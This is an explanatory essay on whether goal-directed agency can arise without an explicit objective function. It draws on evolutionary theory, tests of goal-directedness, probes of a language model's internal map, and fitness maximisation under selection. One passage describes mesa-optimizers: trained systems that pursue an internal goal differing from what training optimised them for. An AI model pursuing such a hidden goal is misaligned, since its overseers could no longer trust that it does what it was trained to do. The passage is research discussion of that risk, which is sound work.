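# Can general agency emerge without any explicit objective function?

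## What does it mean for agency to emerge without an objective function?

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Engineers who build artificial agents usually start with an *objective function*, a rule that assigns each outcome or output a number for some process to increase or decrease. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and training would adjust the program until it won often. Animals instead arose through natural selection, which *Natural Induction* briefly defines as the differential survival and reproduction of randomly varying types. This process has no foresight, but it produced animals that prepare for the future, from jays that store acorns for the winter to people who save for retirement.

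Darwin explained how design can appear without a designer. As the review *Teleonomy* recounts, it is enough for organisms to have heritable differences, some of which affect survival. Agency goes beyond apparent design, since a wing only looks designed for flying, while the bird using it pursues a goal. If evolution could produce agents without having a goal itself, perhaps other processes could too, such as evolution inside a computer or training a language model only on text. Whether they could do so "without an objective function" depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three different situations.

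### The basic terms

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, defines learning in terms of an objective function. Wear and tear changes a robot over time, but this is not learning because no measure of performance improves. On this view, nothing could learn without an objective, and the useful questions are what the objective measures and where it came from.

Objectives come in several kinds. A *task objective* scores success at a job that a designer chose, such as spotting tumours in X-rays. A *loss* is the number that training reduces, typically a measure of error. A *reward* is a number that a learner receives after it acts, and training increases the total reward received over time. This total usually gives later rewards less weight: *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount *γ* lies between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives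 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

*Fitness* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In biology, it means expected reproductive success. In evolutionary computing, where programmers breed programs or designs, it means a score they define to select which candidates reproduce. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call the computing term a metaphor for the pressure to adapt in nature and point out that such a score in effect acts as an objective function.

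A *goal* is an outcome that a whole system tends to bring about by varied means and despite disturbance. For example, a fox goes round an obstacle in its path, while a rolling stone stops at the first ledge. Having a goal is only part of being an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from an account of agency with four conditions: the system has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it uses them to steer its behaviour.

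*General agency* is the ability to pursue many different goals in many different surroundings, including unfamiliar ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a minimal formal version. A simple goal there consists of a set of desired situations and a time limit, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, or into alternatives of which any one will do. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It meets the standard if, for every goal of up to *n* steps,

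probability of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the best probability any agent could achieve,

where *δ* is the tolerated rate of failure. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

This definition sets no condition on how the agent came about, so an evolved creature could satisfy it as well as a trained program. The goal is an input from outside, so a system could be a very capable general agent in this sense and have no goal of its own until somebody supplied one. The definition also covers only one environment at a time, which leaves out the part of general agency that concerns unfamiliar surroundings.

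### How training and selection change a system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large formulas containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random values and proceeds by *gradient descent*. The computer runs the network on some examples, calculates the loss, and works out for every parameter whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes form the gradient. The computer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure many times with new examples. In symbols, *θ* becomes *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the parameters, *L* for the loss and *η* for the size of the step. When the network is a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the network gives a probability to every word (in practice, often a fragment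 of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed, so it is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Training on reward often uses similar arithmetic, but there is no right answer to compare with. Instead, the learner acts and receives a reward, and the adjustment makes actions that led to high reward more probable.

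Evolution by selection does not require a gradient. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation and differences in fitness. Things make copies of themselves, the copies contain errors, and some of the altered copies leave more copies than others. Those variants make up a larger share of the next generation, and new errors add to the old ones. Even small advantages compound quickly. If a variant leaves eleven offspring for every ten its rival leaves, and the two start in equal numbers, it will outnumber the rival by more than a hundred to one after fifty generations. A researcher can run this process on a computer in two ways. In the first, which resembles horse breeding, the program measures, for example, how far each simulated robot walks before it falls, and breeds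 from those that went farthest. In the second, digital organisms compete for processing time or storage space, and those that last long enough to copy themselves leave descendants.

A process that relies on random variation can still have an objective. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) describes a very simple form of artificial evolution, in which a program makes small random changes to a single neural network and accepts or rejects each with a certain probability. With a suitable acceptance rule, this procedure approximates gradient descent on the loss without ever calculating a gradient, though the match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small changes. Whether such a process has an objective therefore depends on the rule for keeping or rejecting changes, even when the changes themselves are random.

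### Three meanings of "no objective"

Sometimes "without an objective function" means only that nobody specified a task. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search*, for example, breeds simulated robots that behave differently from earlier ones, and ignores whether they get closer to solving a problem. The method still optimizes a score, however. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the programmer has to choose a measure of difference that suits the domain.

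A much stronger claim is that the process contains no score at all. Schmidgall (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that evolution is a property of reproducing organisms and only appears to be an overarching algorithm acting on them. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) likewise holds that nature contains no physical fitness-evaluation function. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe survival as more like a pass mark than a quantity to maximise, since an organism is either viable or not. A biologist can count offspring afterwards and call the average fitness, but that number summarises what happened, and no step of the process uses it. Whether selection nevertheless behaves as if it maximised something is a separate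 dispute that counting offspring alone cannot settle.

The phrase can also mean that a score exists but no designer chose it. Pleasure, pain and hunger guide an animal's learning roughly as reward guides a program's. Hamidi and Deacon contrast AI, where the engineer provides the reward function, with animals, whose motivation goes back to evolution. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that nature defines no reward function for organisms and that evolution must have given them some kind of intrinsic preferences.

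In engineering, the designer's role is usually obvious. In the common case, according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a designer has a goal in mind and conveys it to a separate learner through the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how designers may replace the original reward with a more informative one to speed up learning. A program that sets its own goals would weaken the link between the designer's goal and the learner's. Gershman proposes one that chooses goals based on its own internal state, although a person would still write the rule for choosing them.

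A process with no score has no task objective and no score that a designer chose. But as six common cases show, a process that lacks both of these can still have a score.

| Process | Did anyone specify a task? | Is there a score? | Did a designer choose the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reward | Usually, such as winning a game | Yes, the reward | Usually |
| Next-word prediction | No | Yes, the loss | Yes |
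| Novelty search | No | Yes, difference from earlier behaviour | Yes |
| Artificial evolution with a written fitness score | Usually, such as walking far | Yes, the fitness score | Yes |
| Artificial evolution with survival only | No | No | There is none to choose, but a designer wrote the rules of the world |
| Biological evolution | No | None that the process consults | No |

Next-word prediction is the case most likely to mislead. Nobody asks the network to translate, argue or make plans, so it has no task objective in the ordinary sense, but every step of its training follows an explicit loss. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preferred this loss to task benchmark scores as a measure of progress. Predicting text is arguably itself a task that a designer chose, but the loss doesn't reward the network for bringing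 anything about in the world. If it did, the appearance of an agent would be unsurprising.

So if a *base model*, a language model trained only on prediction, turned out to pursue goals, it would show agency without a task objective, but it would still have been trained on an objective function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) denies that such a model is goal-directed, and traces the goals of language models to later training on instructions and human feedback. A chatbot with this later training belongs partly in the table's top row, so its behaviour is poor evidence about what prediction alone produces.

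Artificial worlds that select organisms only by survival come closer to nature. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that they leave out a fixed fitness function because it would imply a best possible state, beyond which evolution could not progress. But the builder must still supply a first organism and design the medium in which it lives, including its equivalent of the laws of physics. In many of these worlds, the builder also fixes parts of how organisms reproduce. In Tierra, a well-known example, the organisms are programs that copy their own instructions, but the system automatically gives each offspring its own virtual processor. Such choices can influence which organisms survive, even without an explicit fitness function.

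### Where an objective can sit

So far the objective has belonged to the process that shapes a system. The system can also have its own objective, which may differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's "purpose", which is what a designer or training process optimized it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose, because somebody searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in, but it has no goal, because it doesn't search for anything itself. Most image classifiers also lack a goal. Training reduces their errors, but they don't pursue an objective when they run.

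People's goals can conflict with what selection favoured in their ancestors. A couple who decide not to have children may be pursuing their goals competently even though they are not reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to illustrate how training might produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective. They call evolution an evocative analogy but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

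A process with an explicit score can produce things without goals, such as an image classifier, or it might produce something whose goal differs from the score. In the strict sense, agency emerges without an objective function when a process with no score produces something that has goals. If natural selection really has no score, then people are an example, and the open question is whether anything else could be.

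An objective can also be part of an observer's description, and even very simple systems can be described as having one. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. Even a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Some researchers think all talk of goals is like this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Hubinger and colleagues disagree, at least about optimizers. They hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm running inside it, regardless of its outward behaviour. If the sceptics are right, a claim that goals emerged in a system is partly a claim about the person describing it, and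 it needs a test that can distinguish a system like a fox from one like a thermostat.

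## How can one tell whether a system has goals?

People readily attribute goals to what they see. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple patterns of motion were enough to give observers the impression of living things with aims. An observer's impression is therefore weak evidence of goals, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have looked for stricter tests.

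### Marks of a goal in behaviour

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews an account of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended in 1977. The account has two main marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it keeps heading for that end when disturbed, because changes inside the system compensate. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90% by producing more urine when someone drinks a lot and less when they sweat a lot.

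Nagel did not want to count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, although it seems to have both marks. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back if somebody nudges it. But gravity and the shape of the bowl explain everything it does. He added a further requirement, orthogonality, to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, but the marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back.

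Okasha finds this requirement obscure and argues that no version of the approach has worked. The marble is one difficulty, and goals that a system never reaches are another. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so the goal can't simply be the state in which the process ends. People are a further difficulty because they often have a goal but give up at the first obstacle or change their minds.

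Flexible behavior that looks like planning can also have a simple cause. The *Portia* spider seems to scan the terrain before it sets off after prey, then makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way. Experiments that Okasha describes found that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view.

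The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed tests that intervene more directly. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. The second test is whether an animal can learn that a different action now produces the food. Dickinson argued that rats pass both, though Okasha considers the second too strict, since an animal might act on a desire without being able to work out new causes and effects. The first test is useful well beyond rats because it changes the value of the outcome without changing how to reach it. The marble cannot be tested this way, because the only way to make it stop somewhere else is to change the forces on it.

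### The intentional stance

Dennett approached the question through prediction, and Abel and colleagues summarise his three levels of description. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts a system from its physical properties. An observer taking the *design stance* relies on how the system is built to work. An observer taking the *intentional stance* assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. It would be hopeless to predict a strong chess program's moves by tracing the currents in its chips, but an observer can predict them well by assuming that it is trying to win and working out its best move.

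Sources differ on what success with this method shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, we should accept that when it is useful to describe a system as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one. Dennett saw no sharp line between having goals and behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks this may well be right, but adds that there are still clear cases on both sides.

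Usefulness is an imperfect test because it depends on what the observer knows, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and dropped those explanations when they had better ones. A goal may be the best available explanation of a system's behavior only because nobody yet understands its mechanism. The evidence for a goal is much stronger if it still helps predict the behavior after someone has looked for a simpler explanation, as the experimenters did with the spider.

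### Every behaviour maximises something

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as an objective function, which they call a *utility function*. One might say that a system has goals if it behaves as though it were maximising some utility function, but Shah objects that everything passes this test.

A device that only twitches can be described as perfectly maximising a utility function. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the movement the device makes after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The device then scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. The same construction works for a rock or a fox. Requiring consistent preferences doesn't help, because nothing the device does conflicts with *U*. Abel and colleagues mention a simpler case from research on inferring rewards from behaviour, in which a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because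 it makes every action equally good.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some function of this sort, but argues that what matters is whether treating the object as a maximiser is a good idea. It isn't for the twitching device, because one would have to know every twitch before writing down *U*, so *U* predicts nothing new. With a fox, one can use the short description "catch the rabbit" to predict where it will probably go in a field where nobody has watched it before.

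Shah suggests looking at how a system behaves in new situations. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses equally well, but one reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each move in an enormous table. An observer could not tell them apart by watching their ordinary games. If the rules were reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program would still play perfectly, while the one using the table would lose to almost anyone. Shah admits that he has no theoretical way to separate real goals from artificial ones such as "follow this exact table".

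### Scoring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function, the more goal-directed those decisions are towards that function.

The evaluator first draws a diagram of causes and effects: what the system observes, what it does, and what happens as a result. The next step is to work out how a system with that utility function would behave at each level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. Many behaviours achieve the same average utility, so the method takes the most random of them, which adds no assumptions beyond the level of competence. For a single decision this gives

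probability of choosing option *a* = e^(*βu*(*a*)) / sum of e^(*βu*) over all the options,

where *u*(*a*) is the expected utility of option *a*. The number *β* measures competence. At zero the choices are random, and as *β* grows the better option becomes more and more likely. The evaluator finds the *β* that best predicts the real system, takes the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choices, and subtracts what random guessing would have scored.

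Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the side with cheese is worth 1 and the other side 0. The mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best fit is *β* = ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores only 0.19. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because *β* can be negative and consistent avoidance isn't random either.

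When a system makes many decisions in a row, the program works backwards from the last one to find the value of each earlier choice. It then compares the utility the real system achieves with the utility the model achieves, raises *β* if the real system does better, lowers it if it does worse, and repeats until the two match. If the evaluator doesn't know the goal, the program can also adjust the utility function to find the one that predicts best. That search may miss the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound. The version with an unknown goal matters most for emergent agency, where by definition nobody wrote the goal down.

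MacDermott and colleagues tested two scores, one for the official goal and one for an unknown goal, in a small simulated world with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes blew the system off course. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the system's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares described its behaviour better.

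The measure deals with the twitching device by letting the evaluator exclude the system's own movements from the outcomes. If utility depends only on where the cheese ends up, and twitching has no effect on the cheese, the score is zero. If utility can depend on the movements themselves, any system that behaves completely predictably gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. The score always depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes, and a low score may mean only that the right one was left out.

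The marble would still get the highest possible score. An observer could treat its direction of roll as a decision and its resting place as the outcome, and it always rolls towards the bottom. The score measures only how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, and a law of motion also predicts far better than that. A fairer test would compare the goal with an explanation that doesn't involve goals. MacDermott and colleagues cite a method by Laurent Orseau and co-workers (2018) that does something like this, estimating the probability that a system is an agent and the probability that it is "just a device".

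The measure has other limits. The evaluator must be able to run different behaviours in the system's surroundings, so recordings of what the system did are not enough. The calculation may be impractical in large, realistic settings. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical systems can score very differently if one early choice takes them to different places. Finally, the measure cannot always separate ends from means. If a system affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome as on the later one. For example, if a mouse can avoid hunger only by eating cheese, it will look at least as interested in cheese as in avoiding hunger.

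A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. They estimated what each model was capable of by testing the parts of the task separately, then scored how much of the possible improvement over random choice it achieved. If random choices give 15 cm on average and a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, a model that builds 16 cm scores 0.5. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They often measured the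 blocks less carefully when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. In another test, the researchers knocked down a model's tower and recorded whether it started again, which is close to Nagel's persistence. These tests measure how hard a system works towards a goal it was given, but they can't reveal a goal that nobody suspects.

### Looking inside

Okasha concludes that if goal-directedness is a real property, what goal-directed systems share must lie in their inner mechanism. His best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. For example, a system could compare that state with its present situation and act to reduce the difference. Training a network only to minimise a loss doesn't rule out such states. *Can AI systems have free will?* notes that such a network could acquire internal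 states that work like beliefs as a by-product.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with a search for such states. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a text map of a square grid with walls and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. There were ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

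The model's moves were all optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in the mazes. Accuracy also fell with grid size, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. They suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

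They then looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to extract a particular fact from these numbers. They used probes to classify each square of the grid as a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It located the walls only roughly, but its predicted positions for the goal and the model were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

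With this reconstructed map, Arghal and colleagues could test whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map inside the model. If so, the model would be pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the reconstructed map. This is suggestive, but an imprecise map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the reconstructed map accounted for only 82.5% of moves, compared with about 87% for the real grid. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the map fit the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

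Another probe was used to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations. With activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the problem in writing, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. It predicted five moves in a row correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, although a guesser who knew that moves often repeat would do better than 0.1%.

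The evidence is weakest on whether the model uses the information that probes can read from it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the starting position was different. Replacing a single layer's activations at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, and only at the text of the map itself or just before the answer. So a probe can read roughly where the goal is, but nobody has shown that the states it reads steer the model. The study tests a method of finding goals but does not show a goal emerging by itself, because the goal came from the prompt and the model had been through much more training than prediction alone.

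### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen doubt that either approach measures an objective property. Their main argument is that behaviour doesn't determine how finely to describe a goal. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One more condition can be added to any goal that consists of certain conditions, and if the added condition held whenever the behaviour was observed, the behaviour fits both goals equally well.

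They also describe a practical difficulty when there are two mice in the grid, because what each should do may depend on what the other will do. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the computation required by the usual solution methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard say the argument also applies to probes. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese while its brain registers only something yellow. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether probes could tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks' purpose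 was only to sort points into two groups, and they didn't pursue anything. Arghal and colleagues also read activations during a task instead of parameters, and goals are probably easier to find there. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from behaviour as well. They ask whether a system looks close to optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this method too.

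The best reply to the argument about fine-grained goals is to run more experiments. Two descriptions of a goal that differ in content usually predict different behaviour in some situation. Offering the mouse a yellow block, or cheese when it is already full, would rule out some of the candidates. For GPT-OSS-20B, "reach the goal square" and "reach the goal square and collect keys" predicted the same moves when a door was in the way, but different moves when there was no door and the key was useless. If two descriptions agree in every situation that could arise, choosing between them makes no difference to prediction. Experiments will never exhaust the list of candidates, so the exact content of a goal may stay uncertain, but it can still be clear whether a system has some goal closely related to cheese.

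Researchers must still choose what to measure. Abel and colleagues agree that every judgement about agency depends on a *reference frame*, which includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. They also suggest that observers could choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but two people who agree on the frame can still find out who is right about the speed of a train. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

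### How much evidence is enough?

At a minimum, the evaluator should name an outcome beyond the system's own movements before running the test. The evaluator then changes the situation so that the usual movements no longer produce that outcome, for example by moving the cheese in a maze or putting a wall across the usual path. The system has to find another way to reach the outcome, within the limits of its abilities. The named outcome also has to predict the system's behavior better than chance and better than any rule or physical law that leaves goals out.

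A thermostat fails on the last point. It holds a room at 20 degrees even when somebody opens a window, but "heat when the room is below 20" predicts everything it does, and if its heater breaks it has no other way to warm the room. The marble fails for the same reason, and so does the spider's apparent planning once experimenters know about the horizontal lines. A fox that finds its usual gap in the hedge closed and goes round by the gate is much harder to predict without mentioning the rabbit. Okasha doubts that anyone will ever write down fully explicit criteria, and people still have to use judgement, above all about how hard to look for a simpler rule before accepting that a system has a goal.

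Anyone who claims that a represented goal causes the behaviour needs evidence from inside the system, which this minimum does not include. Changing the internal state to represent a different goal should redirect the system towards that goal. Reading the goal from the activations is not enough to show that it causes the behaviour.

When nobody has given a system a task, there is no prompt or reward from which to take the candidate goal, so the evaluator has to infer it from what the system does. The evaluator then has to check whether that goal predicts the system's behaviour in situations that played no part in choosing it. Otherwise, an evaluator with enough freedom in choosing the goal could find one that fits even the twitching device.

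## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Textbooks on animal behaviour often state that natural selection maximises fitness. If it did, evolution would have a hidden objective function, and animals would not be an example of agency that arose without one. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, ecologists routinely predict what animals will do by assuming that selection maximises some measure of fitness, but most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that theory can justify the assumption.

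### The Price equation

The most general description of selection comes from George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolutionary theory. His equation gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each parent, such as the length of a bird's beak. A parent's relative fitness, *w*, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so the average is always 1. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and the trait, defines selection. It is positive if parents with higher values tend to leave more offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between one parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. E(*w*Δ*z*) defines transmission, which covers every systematic difference between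 parents and their offspring.

Suppose half the birds have 10 mm beaks and a relative fitness of 0.8, and the other half have 12 mm beaks and a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance is 0.2 mm, so selection alone would raise the average from 11 to 11.2 mm. If every chick's beak grew 0.05 mm shorter than its parent's, transmission would reduce that average by 0.05 mm.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. But the equation is true of any change, whether a population is improving or heading for extinction, so it can't show that selection has an objective.

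Fitness itself can take the place of *z*. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so selection seems bound to raise average fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that in a simple model without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. When the model includes mutation, average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

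This simple case fits a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, of a landscape in which height represents average fitness and selection pushes a population up the nearest hill.

### When selection lowers average fitness

The picture fails when an organism's fitness depends on who else is present. One example is a population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each organism's score is the number of offspring it leaves, and the offspring are exact copies of it. Two cooperators score 3 each, and two defectors score 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

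If 90% of the population cooperate, a cooperator's expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a defector's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Cooperators therefore make up 2.43 / 2.89 of the next generation, or about 84%. With fewer cooperators to play against, both types score lower, and the average falls to about 2.82.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
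|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Average fitness continues to fall towards 1, and selection is the only cause, because there is no mutation, chance or change in the environment. Defectors always have more offspring than cooperators, and every additional defector lowers everyone's fitness. Neither type has a fixed fitness, so there is no fixed landscape on which one type is higher than the other. Average fitness rises with the share of cooperators, reaching 3 at full cooperation, but selection reduces that share. A few new cooperators cannot reverse the decline. Van Cleve (2023) explains in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* that not cooperating is the stable outcome of this game, because a rare cooperator does worse than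 the defectors around it.

Average fitness can also fall when each combination of genes has a fixed fitness. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations, so a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes. Birch cites a 1964 model in which selection on two genes lowers average fitness and the population settles far from any peak.

Selection may maximise something other than average fitness. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for a more fundamental quantity that would not fall. Any such quantity has to account for populations that cycle. In contests like rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of one rival and then gives way to another. If the population returns to exactly its starting mixture, no quantity that depends only on the mixture can have risen throughout the cycle.

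### What Fisher's theorem shows

The usual authority for the idea that selection raises fitness is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Many readers took it to mean that average fitness can never fall. On the modern reading, which also goes back to Price, it concerns only part of the change. In a version for separate generations that Birch gives,

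partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness.

The *average effect* of a gene is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen individual had one more copy of it. The *additive genetic variance* is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up these effects. The *partial change* is how much average fitness would change if gene frequencies shifted but the average effects stayed the same.

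In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the initial variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)² = 0.325, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2.89 gives 0.11. Average fitness would have risen by this amount, to 3.00, if cooperators had continued to score 2.7 and defectors 4.6. But the spread of defectors lowers both scores, which subtracts 0.19, so average fitness falls to 2.82 even though the theorem is correct.

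Fisher himself seems not to have meant his theorem to describe the evolution of average fitness. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reports that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about that subject, and wondered why Wright kept connecting the theorem with it.

Researchers still disagree about whether the partial change is the part due to selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, thinks it is, and follows Fisher in attributing the rest to a deteriorating environment, which here consists of the other organisms. Birch disagrees, because selection itself caused the deterioration. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch compares selection to someone pushing a population uphill with one hand and reshaping the landscape with the other. Okasha has suggested that the partial change is what selection would do in a constant environment. Birch replies that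 in cases like this one the environment can't stay constant, because selection changes it by acting. Frank sees no resolution in sight and recommends understanding both views. Both sides accept that selection can lower average fitness, so the dispute matters less than it seems for the question of a hidden objective.

### Treating selection or the organism as an agent

Even if selection doesn't maximise anything for the population, it might produce individuals that behave as if they were maximising something for themselves. In a population of defectors, each one scores 1 and would score 0 by cooperating, so each is doing the best it can given what the others do.

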